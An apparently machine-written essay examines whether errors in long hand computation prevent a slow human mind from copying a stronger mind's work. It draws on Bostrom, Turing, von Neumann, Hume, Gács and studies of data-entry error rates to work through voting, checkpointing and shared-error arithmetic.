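# Errors in long hand computation, and whether they stop slow minds from copying a stronger mind's work

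## Whether a slow mind could copy a stronger one by following its steps

Long hand computation is calculation that people do with pen and paper by following fixed rules, sometimes over many thousands of small operations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Church-Turing Thesis*, many thousands of people in business, government and research did this for a living before electronic machines took over, and the word "computer" meant a person who did this work.

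Any computation breaks down into operations so simple that almost anyone can perform them by hand. If everything a powerful mind does is computation, then a much slower mind could in principle reproduce its work by performing the same operations one at a time, given enough paper and time. The two minds would then differ only in how long they take. But people make mistakes, and a long calculation gives them many chances to. Some think these mistakes defeat the argument, while others think they only make the copying even slower.

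A step is the smallest operation in a procedure that a person can do and check separately, such as adding two digits and noting the carry. A chain is a sequence of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. A blunder is a mistake in carrying out a step, such as dropping a digit or misreading a sign. Rounding differs from a blunder because someone who keeps only ten decimals expects the small differences this introduces and can bound them in advance, whereas a blunder is unexpected and can be of any size. A blunder in a chain spoils what comes after it, as happened in William Shanks's nineteenth-century calculation of π.

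The usual defence is redundancy, which means repeating a step so that disagreements reveal errors. This works well when people make different mistakes on different attempts, but it fails against a shared error, which is one that several workers or methods all make. Clerks who correctly add up the same misprinted column will all get the same wrong total, so adding more clerks doesn't help.

### Three kinds of stronger mind

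In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) uses the title word for intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains. He distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees, which is roughly similar in size and does not come only from speed or numbers.

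Speed looks like the easiest of these to copy. Bostrom's example is a brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At a speed-up of one million, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, so a person would need a thousand years to reproduce that day's work at human pace. That assumes the person thinks the emulation's thoughts in the ordinary way. Working through a machine's elementary operations with a pencil is far slower. Bostrom puts a modern microprocessor at about two billion cycles a second. If each cycle counts as one operation, a person doing one operation every second, day and night, would need about 63 years to match one second of one processor, and could make a mistake at any of the two billion steps.

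Bostrom then distinguishes the direct reach of the three forms from their indirect reach, which includes whatever a mind could eventually do by first building another kind of mind. Any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so he counts their indirect reaches as equal. He puts present-day humanity in the same class, supposing that people will eventually be able to create some form of superintelligence.

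A mind's direct reach is what it can do as it stands, and he thinks there may be no definite ranking of speed, numbers and quality by this measure. Other things being equal, speed helps most with a long series of steps that must be done in order, while numbers help most with tasks that people can work on in parallel or that call for many different skills. Quality would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", since it could solve problems that are, for all practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of the other two.

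A slow mind that copies a stronger one's work by hand is trying to extend its direct reach through patience alone. The copying is not indirect reach in Bostrom's sense, because the slow mind builds no successor, but it does not fit neatly under direct reach either.

He deals with that attempt in endnote 14 to the chapter. The argument there relies on the Church–Turing thesis, the thesis that a very simple abstract device, the Turing machine, can compute anything a person could compute by following fixed rules. All three forms of superintelligence could simulate a Turing machine if they had unlimited memory and time, so they are equivalent by this formal criterion. An average human with unlimited scrap paper and time could do it too, and so is equivalent to them by the same criterion.

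Bostrom grants this but sets it aside, because he is concerned with what a system can achieve in practice, "with finite memory and in reasonable time". He writes that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to implement a Turing machine, as conceivably could a gifted and docile chimpanzee, yet that person is presumably incapable of independently developing general relativity. Part of what the person lacks is a procedure to follow, and choosing one is a different problem from carrying it out.

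Bostrom's endnote limits the slow mind by memory and time, but not by accuracy. This is a little surprising, because elsewhere in the same chapter he lists reliability among the advantages of digital minds. He observes that biological neurons are less reliable than transistors, and that noisy components need redundant encoding, which uses several elements to do the work of one. Brains also tire after a few hours. He puts human working memory at no more than four or five chunks of information at a time, which is partly why people must use "plodding calculation" to work out relationships that a larger memory might grasp whole. These limits also apply to the person in the endnote, who has unlimited scrap paper.

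### Turing's person with paper

The idea that a person can run any computation goes back to Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which introduced his machines. Turing arrived at them by describing a person who computes on paper ruled into squares. The person observes only a limited number of squares at once and can be in only a finite number of "states of mind". The current state of mind and the observed symbols together determine what the person does and which state of mind follows. Each operation either changes one symbol or moves the person's attention to a square within a fixed distance. A machine with one internal condition for each state of mind can do the same work.

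In a second version of the argument, Turing removes the mind almost entirely. He supposes that the computer, a person working by hand, never does more than one step at a sitting, then leaves and forgets about the job. Before leaving, the computer writes a note of instructions good enough for someone to carry out the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper then contain the whole state of the calculation. This set-up is about as favourable to a slow mind as possible, because a different person could do each step without remembering the earlier ones or understanding what the calculation is for.

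Turing set out to show that a machine can do whatever a human computer can. The copying argument relies on the converse, that a human computer can do whatever a machine can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this converse as easy to show, because a Turing machine's program is itself a list of exact instructions that a person can follow without insight or ingenuity. But its definition of such a procedure, called an "effective" method, requires the right result in a finite number of steps only "if carried out without error".

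Turing's first example of a machine makes it easy to see how much hangs on that condition. The machine writes the endless sequence 010101..., leaving a blank square after each figure. With its four conditions numbered, the instructions are these:

| Condition | What to do | Next condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write 0, move one square right | 2 |
| 2 | Move one square right | 3 |
| 3 | Write 1, move one square right | 4 |
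| 4 | Move one square right | 1 |

If a person following this table writes a 1 where a 0 belongs, only that figure is wrong, because no step in the table depends on earlier figures. The result is different if the person writes the first figure correctly but then puts condition 1 in the note for the next worker instead of condition 2. That worker writes a second 0 and follows the table correctly from then on. The sequence now runs 001010..., and every figure after the first is wrong for its place. Each slip is a single wrong mark on paper, but the second makes all the later figures wrong because the next step depends on the note.

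No such slip can happen in Turing's model, because he assumes that each state of the calculation determines the next by rule. He comes close to the subject in one passage, where he remarks that a reader can recognise a theorem numbered below a thousand at a glance, but would have to compare a reference to "Theorem 157767733443477" figure by figure, possibly ticking the figures off in pencil to avoid counting any twice. The ticking guards against a human mistake, but within the model it always works.

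The 1936 paper could safely leave out slips because Turing wanted to know what rule-following can produce at all. Problems arise when someone treats the idealised person as a real one. The Encyclopedia gives an example unrelated to errors. A truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the variables in a logical formula, is an effective method for testing whether the formula is true in all cases. But it is unworkable by hand for any formula with more than a few variables, since each added variable doubles the number of rows, and twenty variables give over a million.

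### The 2014 exchange

In October 2014 a reading group on the forum LessWrong discussed Bostrom's third chapter under the weekly post *Superintelligence 5*. One participant brought up note 14 but made a bolder claim than the book does, that humans can solve all computable problems because they can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, very slowly. The participant left out Bostrom's proviso about unlimited paper and his point that what matters is what can be done in practice. Without these, the claim seemed to imply that a quality superintelligence is just a radically faster human.

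One answer was that speed and quality improve in different ways. A faster system shortens every task by the same proportion, while a better method can suddenly cut the time for one particular task. Another participant noted that making fewer mistakes looks like an improvement in quality, but a researcher can also reduce errors by running an experiment more times, and a faster mind has time for more runs. If that holds generally, a mind can become more accurate by taking more time, and the slow mind in the thought experiment has unlimited time.

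One objection was that humans "cannot simulate a Turing machine because they are too inaccurate". The proposed solution, for a person who fails at any mechanical operation with 5% probability, was to put the computation into a form that resists errors. Without this, such a person would get through a hundred operations in a row without a mistake only about six times in a thousand.

The reply also covered worse patterns of failure. A person might make arbitrary errors for stretches that are usually short but occasionally very long. Or the person might get one in twenty types of task wrong every time. Asking again would not help in the second case, so the computation would have to be done in a way that avoids the operation the person gets wrong. The commenter thought that even this was "not-so-hard", but did not say how to do it.

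One participant had emulated a Turing machine in a class and, from that experience, expected that "a massive team of people would have a hard time with the task". The participant cited double-entry bookkeeping, which is slow and error-prone, to show the limits of human accuracy, and argued that error rates are a fundamental element of intelligence.

Neither side had much evidence. The class exercise is one person's recollection, and we can learn little from it about a team with a system of checks. Bookkeeping is a better example, but it supports both sides. Double entry is a form of redundancy that records every transaction in two places so that the totals have to agree, and businesses have relied on it for centuries. The totals will still agree, though, if a clerk misreads an invoice and enters the wrong amount in both places.

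### A barrier, a cost, or a matter of checking

The exchange leaves three positions open. The first is that errors are a real barrier, and that past some length no person or team will complete a computation correctly, whatever they do. The case for this is stronger than it may look, because checkers also get tired and misread figures, and any correction is another step that someone can get wrong. On this view, a mind's error rate is a limit much like its working memory, and patience will not remove it.

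On the second position, errors only slow the work down. If the slow mind does each step five times and takes a vote, the work takes at least five times as long, which doesn't matter if its time is unlimited. Mathematicians have proved that unreliable steps can give reliable results, though the proofs make assumptions about how the steps fail. The position is most convincing as a claim about what is possible in principle. Bostrom's "reasonable time" is a much stricter limit, and a large enough slowdown would exceed it.

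The third position is that people can correct errors only where they can check a step by itself, so whether a slow mind could copy a stronger one depends on the work. Bostrom takes a similar view when he describes problems that a loosely organised collective might never solve, however large it grew. He says these would tend to involve many interdependencies that "do not permit of independently verifiable solution steps". He is writing about finding solutions, which is harder than copying them, but the same condition matters for copying.

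A computation in Turing's form seems to meet that condition automatically. The note and the observed symbols determine the right move, so a second person can redo any step without knowing anything about the rest. For work of this kind, the third position is nearly the same as the second. They still differ because checkers can share an error. If the rule book contains a misprint, or if everyone in the room misreads the same badly written figure, each separate check passes and the result is still wrong. Much of what a stronger mind produces may also never reach the copyist as a list of small steps. For instance, judging a single line of a long argument can require understanding the whole, which leaves a slow reader with no small piece to check.

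## How errors build up, and how repetition removes them

Suppose that a human computer gets each step wrong with probability q, the per-step error rate, and that errors on different steps are independent. The chance of getting one step right is then 1 − q, and the chance of getting n steps right in a row is (1 − q)^n.

The chance of finishing without a mistake shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. At an error rate of 1%, half of all runs have failed by step 69. At 0.1%, half have failed by step 693, so a worker who is ten times as careful gets only ten times as far. The chance of completing a million steps at 0.1% is about 10^−434. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, a person could make only about one mistake in 1.4 million steps. For a 95% chance, the limit is about one in 20 million.

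The formula gives the chance of making no mistakes, which is slightly lower than the chance of a right answer because two mistakes sometimes cancel. Cancellation helps little in a long computation. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann considered a component that stores a yes or no by passing it round a loop, and that flips it by mistake with probability ε on each pass. After s passes, the stored value is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. If ε is 1%, this probability is 57% after a hundred passes, and after a thousand it is above one half by less than one part in a billion. Von Neumann called such a result irrelevant rather than incorrect, because it no longer depends on the input.

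### Why extra digits help with rounding but not with blunders

Rounding errors build up too, but extra digits can absorb them. If a million numbers are added, each rounded to the last decimal place kept, each is off by at most half a unit in that place. The total is then off by at most 500,000 units, which six extra digits can absorb. In practice the errors mostly cancel, because some numbers are rounded up and others down, and the total is typically off by about 290 units.

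Some calculations magnify rounding errors. If every step doubles the error, a hundred steps multiply it by about 10^30, so the worker has to carry about thirty extra digits. That is tedious, but the worker knows from the start how many digits to carry.

Extra digits don't reduce the error caused by a blunder. Someone who writes 7 instead of 1 in the leading place gets the same large error whether ten digits follow or forty. Longer numbers also make blunders more likely, because there are more digits to copy.

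### Checkpoints

One way to guard against blunders is to check the work after each block of steps and redo the block if it is wrong. At an error rate of 1% per step, a block of 100 steps has no errors about 37% of the time, so each block needs about 2.7 attempts on average. A job of a million steps then takes about 2.7 million steps. The number of attempts rises steeply with the length of the block, and a block of 1,000 steps would need about 23,000.

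Short blocks waste less work but need more checks. If a check takes as long as ten steps, checking after every step makes the job about eleven times as long as it would be for someone who never made mistakes. Checking after every hundred steps makes it about three times as long. The best block length is about 27 steps, which makes the job 1.8 times as long.

These figures assume that the check always detects an error. If it instead misses one bad block in a hundred, about 1.7% of the blocks that pass are wrong, and the chance that all 10,000 blocks in the million-step job are right is about 10^−75. For a 95% chance of finishing correctly, the check could miss only about three bad blocks in a million.

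For a few tasks, the answer can be tested reliably without repeating the work. For instance, someone who has factored a large number can multiply the factors together and compare the product with the original number. For most calculations, though, the only way to check a block is to do it again.

### Voting at every step

When repetition is the only check, workers can settle each step by a vote. Several people do the same step separately, or one person does it several times, and each answer counts as a vote. They accept an answer once it leads every other answer by k votes (the voting margin), then go on to the next step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this rule to take a language model through a puzzle of over a million steps, and worked out how the amount of computation it needs grows.

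If a step has only two possible answers, the chance that the right one wins is

1 / (1 + (q/(1 − q))^k).

The formula follows from pairing sequences of votes. If a sequence ends with the right answer k votes ahead, switching every vote in it gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is ((1 − q)/q)^k times as probable as its partner. Every sequence that the right answer wins has such a partner, so the odds in favour of the right answer are ((1 − q)/q)^k to 1.

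Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 1 − 2q on average, so reaching a lead of k takes about k/(1 − 2q) votes. The table shows the smallest k for which a million steps are all right with at least 95% probability.

| Per-step error rate | Voting margin k | Votes per step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 99.0% |
| 5% | 6 | 6.7 | 97.9% |
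| 10% | 8 | 10.0 | 97.7% |
| 20% | 13 | 21.7 | 98.5% |
| 40% | 42 | 210 | 96.1% |

At a 1% error rate, a margin of three would leave about one error in a million steps, so the job would succeed only 36% of the time. A margin of four is enough. At a 5% error rate, the job succeeds 67% of the time with a margin of five and 98% of the time with a margin of six. Even someone who is wrong 40% of the time can finish the job, but they need 210 votes a step.

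The rule keeps the number of votes low because workers add more only when the answers disagree. At an error rate of 1%, the first four votes are all correct on 96% of steps, and the workers can move on at once. A fixed-size panel deciding by simple majority would need nine members to reach the 95% target.

Many steps have more than two possible answers. A person who adds two digits can write any of nine wrong digits, so wrong votes tend to scatter. Meyerson and colleagues know of no exact formula for this general case, so they assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer.

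Longer jobs need only slightly larger margins. At an error rate of 1%, each extra vote in the margin makes a surviving error about 99 times less likely, so it allows a job about 99 times as long at the same overall risk. A margin of four is enough for nearly five million steps, and a margin of seven for a trillion. The margin k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps n, and the total number of votes grows with n log n.

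A person who made no mistakes would need 63 years to copy one second of a processor's work, which is two billion operations. With a 1% error rate, the voting margin has to be six, and the job takes about 390 years. With a 5% error rate, it takes about 630 years. These figures leave out the time spent comparing answers, but the increase is still modest, and 63 years was already too long for one person.

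If each worker did the whole calculation and they voted only on the final results, almost none of them would have a correct result to vote for. With a million steps and an error rate of 0.1% per step, about 10^434 workers would have to finish before one did so without an error, and the vote needs at least k error-free results.

Voting on blocks has the same problem on a smaller scale. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that having workers vote only once every m steps multiplies the work by about 1/(1 − q)^(m − 1). At an error rate of q = 1%, the factor is 2.7 for blocks of 100 steps and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000.

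The problem also affects final results that are only a yes or a no. In von Neumann's loop, a value that has gone round a thousand times, with an error rate of 1% on each pass, is so close to a coin toss that a vote would need roughly 10^18 separate runs to recover it.

### Hume's regress

The voting formula assumes that nobody miscounts the votes or miscopies the winning answer onto the next sheet, but people can make errors in these steps too. If a second person checks the count, someone may have to check that person as well.

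In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume turned this worry into an argument against relying on reason alone. He wrote that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so every piece of reasoning needs a second judgement about how far to trust it. He pointed to merchants, who arrange their accounts for extra security rather than relying only on their accountant's skill.

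Hume also thought that no sum is short enough to be certain. Anyone can shorten a long addition little by little until only two numbers are left, without finding a length at which probability turns into knowledge. And if each small addition were certain, the long sum would be certain too.

This leads to a regress, because the judgement about one's own reliability is also fallible and needs a third judgement, which needs a fourth. Hume held that each new doubt takes away some of the original confidence until none is left, because "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*".

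Hume did not think that anyone could live by this conclusion. He argued that after the first two or three reflections the mind is under strain and further doubts lose their force, so people go on believing things. That explains why the argument fails to persuade, but he did not claim to have found a mistake in it. Later readers have been harsher, and David Owen's *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove's verdict that the argument is "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

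One reply to Hume is that an endless series of reductions need not remove all confidence. If successive doubts remove a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth of what remains, and so on through the squares, half of the original confidence is left. Hume could still ask why the doubts should shrink in this way.

A better reply is that he combines the doubts wrongly. He treats each one as a further cut in the chance that the sum is right, but a sum can be right even if the worker has misjudged his own reliability. Suppose a judgement has a 99% chance of being right if the judgement above it is sound, and a 50% chance if it is not. Confidence in the sum is then 99% with one level of doubt, 98.5% with two and 98.3% with three, and it never falls below 98.0% however many levels are added. Each further doubt matters less because it affects confidence in the sum only through all the doubts in between.

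*Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) raises the more basic objection that reason does not oblige anyone to repeat the check. This seems right for calculation. If a clerk's record shows that 95% of his past sums were correct, that figure already includes the effect of every cause of error in them. The record may be inaccurate, but there is no general reason to think it overstates his accuracy, and correcting it could raise or lower the figure.

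Hume's argument is about confidence, and doubting a sum does not change the digits on the paper. But a check can still miss an error, so the practical question is whether fallible checks can keep errors under control when there is no infallible check at the end.

### Von Neumann's unreliable components

Von Neumann answered this question for networks of simple components in which any component may fail, including those that do the checking. He presented the work in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and published it in 1956.

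His basic component, which he called a majority organ, takes three inputs and passes on whatever at least two of them carry. With probability ε it malfunctions and passes on the opposite. Suppose that all three inputs should be the same, and that each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

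ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Outputs like this can be fed into another layer of majority organs, and so on for many layers. If ε is below 1/6 and the initial inputs are more likely to be right than wrong, the error probability settles at about ε + 3ε². For components that fail 1% of the time, it stays close to 1.03% however many layers there are. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error probability drifts towards one half and the signal is lost. This threshold is the main reason to think that errors need not grow with the length of a computation.

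The figure of 1/6 applies only in this favourable arrangement, where three independent signals should all agree. A network that computes something also has to combine signals that are supposed to differ, and errors add up when it does. Von Neumann proved that building everything in triplicate can still control them if ε is below 0.73%. But each extra step in the longest chain triples the number of components. A computation 160 steps deep would need 3^160 of them, which he noted was more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe. The output could also never be more reliable than the last component it passed through.

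His second construction, called multiplexing, avoids both problems. It replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same signal. The bundle means yes if at least 93% of its wires are active and no if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each operation first combines the bundles wire by wire, which tends to increase the number of wrong wires. A restoring stage then shuffles the wires and combines them again, which makes a mostly active bundle almost entirely active and a mostly inactive one almost entirely inactive.

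In human terms, every worker keeps a separate sheet and, after each step, copies down the majority answer among a few randomly chosen colleagues, so no single clerk counts the votes for everyone. At each step, some workers get this wrong, but as long as they are few, the next round corrects their mistakes.

Multiplexing works if each component fails less than 1.07% of the time, and larger bundles can then make the result as reliable as needed. For components that fail 0.5% of the time, von Neumann calculated that a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in two or three out of ten billion. He also calculated that a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 wires in place of each single wire to run for eight hours between errors.

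Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of the time, but perhaps practical for something as finely built as a nervous system. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result, because acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

Von Neumann's design needs 14,000 wires, while the voting formula requires about four votes a step. Part of the gap arises because his components fail at a rate not far below the threshold, and each does very little. His restoring stage is also made of components that fail as often as the rest, whereas the voting formula leaves out the work of counting votes and the errors made in it. A group of clerks probably falls somewhere between the two. Seeing that four slips agree is easier than most arithmetic, and a miscount is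 most dangerous on the few steps where the slips disagree. However, clerks can miscopy the accepted answer on any step, so a group that keeps only one master sheet is again relying on a chain of unchecked steps.

### One worker with reliable paper

Von Neumann's network needs thousands of components working at the same time, but the slow mind in the thought experiment may be one person at a desk, who can attend to only one place at a time.

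Gács (1986) argued that if every part of a computer can fail, reliable computation needs massive parallelism, because stored information decays and something has to keep refreshing it. A single worker cannot keep up once the records are long. If a fixed fraction of the figures on paper changed every second, the worker could correct only a few while errors built up in the rest.

Real paper lasts much longer than that, so we can ask what happens if only the worker makes mistakes. *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays* (Gács, 1989) reports that the computer scientist Manuel Blum asked this about Turing machines. Blum supposed that the machine's internal state can go wrong but its tape, which plays the role of paper, is safe. This is close to Turing's picture of a person who leaves a note for the next worker and may write the wrong instruction in it. Gács thought the problem was technically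 very challenging.

*A Turing Machine Resisting Isolated Bursts Of Faults* (Çapuni and Gács, 2012) describes a machine that recovers from short runs of errors if they are far enough apart. Their later paper, *A reliable Turing machine* (2021), deals with errors that can occur at any step with a small probability. At a faulty step, the machine may write the wrong symbol, enter the wrong state or move the wrong way. Symbols it has already written stay unchanged until it returns to them.

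The construction replaces each square of the original tape with a block of squares called a colony. For each step of the original computation, the machine works through the colony three times, records the three results separately, and changes the stored information only after a majority vote. To help the machine keep its place, each square also stores its position in the colony and how far the work has progressed. The machine frequently goes back over a few squares to check that these records are consistent, and repairs them if they aren't.

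This handles only short bursts of errors. A longer burst could leave the machine in the middle of a stretch of tape that it has overwritten with nonsense. To recover, the machine simulates a second machine that runs the same correction program, the second simulates a third, and so on. Each level handles longer and rarer bursts than the level below.

Çapuni and Gács prove that this works if the error probability ε is small enough. Suppose a perfect machine produces its answer after t steps. At any time after about t(log t)^(α log log t) steps, where α is a constant, the noisy machine shows the same answer with probability at least 1 minus a constant multiple of ε. This bound does not get worse as the computation gets longer.

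The slowdown is greater than for voting but far smaller than for repeating whole runs. If α were 1, a million-step job would take about a thousand times as long and a trillion-step job about 60,000 times as long. The theorem gives no value for α or for the error rate the machine can tolerate, so it shows what is possible in principle, but not that any actual person is accurate enough.

The commenter in the 2014 forum exchange who thought that long stretches of errors were manageable seems to have been right, at least for some patterns of error, but the proof is long and difficult. It also assumes that the chance of errors at all of any ℓ given steps is at most ε^ℓ. If ε is 1%, the chance that five given steps in a row all go wrong must be at most one in ten billion. A tired or confused person would easily break this condition, and the theorem would then not apply.

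The theorem also assumes that faults cannot alter the instructions, because the correction program is built into the machine. For a person, this amounts to having a rule book with no misprints and never persistently misunderstanding it.

### Whether error correction is necessary

These results show that error correction can be enough for computations of any length. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that it is also necessary, and that this is why universal computers are digital. An analogue device represents numbers by continuous quantities such as lengths or voltages, so a slightly wrong value looks like any other valid value, and small errors accumulate. A digital device allows only certain values, so it can correct a slightly wrong value to the nearest allowed one.

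If someone copies a string by cutting each new string to match the last one, the length will drift away from the original. But if they copy the number of knots in the string, that number can stay the same even when the knots come out slightly bigger or smaller each time.

A calculation in von Neumann's lectures supports this view. He considered representing a number between 0 and 1 by the fraction of wires in a bundle that are active. With 20,000 wires, the accuracy is at best about one part in 10,000, and the operations themselves reduce it to about one part in 100. He wrote that after a moderate number of operations, the values look more like random numbers than mathematics.

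The clean-run formula supports Deutsch too, because for any fixed error rate above zero, the chance of a clean run goes to zero as the run gets longer. A low enough error rate is still sufficient without correction for a job of a given length, and every real job has a limited length because no computer, human or electronic, has unlimited memory or time. But this doesn't help a slow mind very much, because people can choose to repeat a step but can't simply choose to make only one mistake in 20 million steps.

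Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood. This does not follow from error correction, which helps a person carry out a procedure but not find one.

### Shared errors and hard steps

The voting formula assumes that votes are independent and equally likely to be wrong. Von Neumann made a similar assumption about his components but admitted that it was unrealistic, because real malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network, and failure rates vary between components and over time. His design shuffles wires at random to prevent one kind of dependence, in which a mistake keeps returning to the same component and is in effect stored in the machine.

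Suppose that every worker makes the same mistake on one step in 100,000. A million steps will contain about ten of these mistakes, and the chance that there are none is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about e^−10, which is roughly one in 22,000. Adding voters does not improve these odds, because they all give the same wrong answer on those steps. For a 95% chance of success, shared errors must occur on no more than about one step in 20 million. A single unchecked worker would need the same accuracy, so voting does not help with shared errors.

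Steps that are only harder than average cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a million-step job has an error rate of 1% on nearly every step but 30% on a hundred of them. The average rate is still almost exactly 1%. If the workers choose a margin of four based on that average, each hard step goes wrong about 3% of the time, and the chance of getting all hundred right is under 4%. A margin of ten on the hard steps would fix this, but the workers would need to know which steps those were.

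If workers get a step wrong more than half the time and agree on the same wrong answer, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. With an error rate of 60%, a margin of four votes gives the right answer 16% of the time, and a margin of six gives it 8% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task.

A second method might help find errors shared by everyone using the first. Suppose two groups use different methods, and everyone within a group makes the same mistakes, at a rate of one step in 100,000. If the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, their results will disagree at about twenty places in a million steps, and they can recheck those steps. The chance that both groups are wrong at the same step anywhere in the job is about one in 10,000. This depends on the methods being separate, so it may fail if both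 take figures from the same misprinted table.

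## How often people make errors and miss them

Much of the evidence on human error rates comes from data entry, in which people type figures from paper forms into a computer. Their errors are easy to count because the correct figure is on the form. Copying figures is also a large part of hand computation, but adding with a carry gives people more ways to go wrong, so error rates are probably higher for calculation than for copying alone.

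### Errors in single steps

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, compared three ways of entering data. They randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to the methods, trained them, and gave each 30 data sheets to enter. One group typed everything once without checking it. In a preliminary analysis, these students averaged 12 errors in about 1,260 entries, an error rate of 0.95%. At that rate, half of all runs would contain an error by the 73rd entry.

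Rates in the field vary much more. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* gives counts from four research sites, each with more than a million entries. Staff entered data twice, and a program listed mismatches between the two versions. The mismatch rate was 2.12% at the worst site and 0.015% at the best, about a 140-fold difference. A mismatch can come from a mistake in either version, so a single typist's error rate would be about half as high. The sites used the same software, so something else must explain the gap, perhaps the staff or how they worked.

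Error rates are higher when people have to work something out. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people building spreadsheets alone made errors in 3.9% of cells. Inspectors of industrial software found errors in about 2% to 4% of lines of code. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, argues that findings on spreadsheet errors must agree with those on human error in other fields, and these figures do. But a spreadsheet cell or a line of code involves several small decisions, so these rates overstate the error rate for a single step in a rule book.

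| Task | Error rate | Point by which half of all runs contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| Typing data, best West African site (mismatches) | 0.015% | about 4,700 entries |
| Flipping a switch, or something equally simple | 0.5% | 139 actions |
| Typing data once, students | 0.95% | 73 entries |
| Typing data, worst West African site (mismatches) | 2.12% | 33 entries |
| Writing computer code | 1.9% to 3.7% | 37 to 19 lines |
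| Filling in a spreadsheet | 3.9% | 18 cells |

Even the best site's error rate is far above one in 20 million steps, the rate a person would need to finish a million-step job reliably without checks.

Some published error rates are partly estimates. In 1980, Swain and Guttmann drafted a guide to such rates for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The data behind the commission's current method come from plants, simulators and experiments, but also from expert judgement.

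The last column of the table assumes that errors are spread evenly, which they often aren't. At Dangassa, one of the West African sites, the two versions disagreed on 1.5% of entries, and each participant's record had about 1,000 entries. 56% of the records had no mismatches, and the rest averaged 35 each. If the mismatches had been spread evenly, only about one record in six million would have had none. Perhaps a clerk sometimes skipped a page or got out of line on a form, so that one slip produced a string of mismatches.

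Clumping like this makes error-free runs much more common than the average error rate suggests. But it also makes each mistake a sign of more mistakes nearby, the kind of pattern that the theorem of Çapuni and Gács rules out.

Error rates also vary from person to person. Of the 197 students in the preliminary analysis, three made wholesale mistakes, such as entering whole questionnaires in the wrong order, and six others got at least 5% of their entries wrong.

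### What checks find and what they leave

Barchard and Pace's other two groups checked their work. The visual checking group compared the screen with the paper sheets after typing. The double entry group typed everything twice and corrected mismatches flagged by the computer. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no checking.

In the preliminary analysis, students averaged 12.0 errors with no check, 11.1 with visual checking and 0.4 with double entry. If the groups were equally accurate typists, visual checking removed about 7% of the errors and double entry about 97%. Visual checking took 25% longer than typing once, and double entry took about 60% longer.

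In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) planted errors in a set of 680 entries and asked 38 students to find and correct them. Students who checked by eye left 12.4 errors on average. Those who watched the screen while someone else read the paper sheets aloud left 1.1, and those who used double entry left 0.5. At these rates, half of all runs of 38 entries would still contain an error after visual checking, while after double entry the runs would have to be about 1,000 entries long. The reason people check so badly by eye isn't obvious, but the researchers suggest that visual checkers get no help in noticing a discrepancy, whereas in double entry the computer points to it. The groups were small, with only seven students in the reading group, so the difference between reading aloud and double entry could easily be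 chance.

A second check can in principle remove most of the errors the first one misses. Suppose that 1% of entries are wrong at first. A check that finds 97% of errors leaves 0.03% of entries wrong, and a second check that is equally good at finding the remaining errors leaves about one entry in 110,000 wrong. Two checks that each find only 7% of errors would leave 0.86% of entries wrong.

The second check will usually do worse than the first, however, because the errors left for it are ones that someone has already missed. Suppose that one error in ten is hard to see, and that each check finds half of the hard errors and 99% of the others. The first check leaves 5.9% of the original errors. If the second check found the same share of errors as the first, it would leave 0.35% of the original errors, but it leaves 2.5% because most of the remaining errors are hard to see.

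Double entry misses errors that appear in both versions of the data. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, 412 students looked for planted errors in 20 data sheets. Double entry was again the most accurate method, but whenever students using it went wrong, they had made the two versions match, sometimes by changing a correct entry to a wrong one. Comparing the versions again would find none of these errors. For the same reason, the West African sites' final error rate of 0% means only that the two versions agreed everywhere.

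The researchers suggest giving the mismatches to a new person, who would be more likely to go back to the original sheets. Some clinical researchers already do this. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes double entry in that field as two people typing the data separately and a third settling any disagreements.

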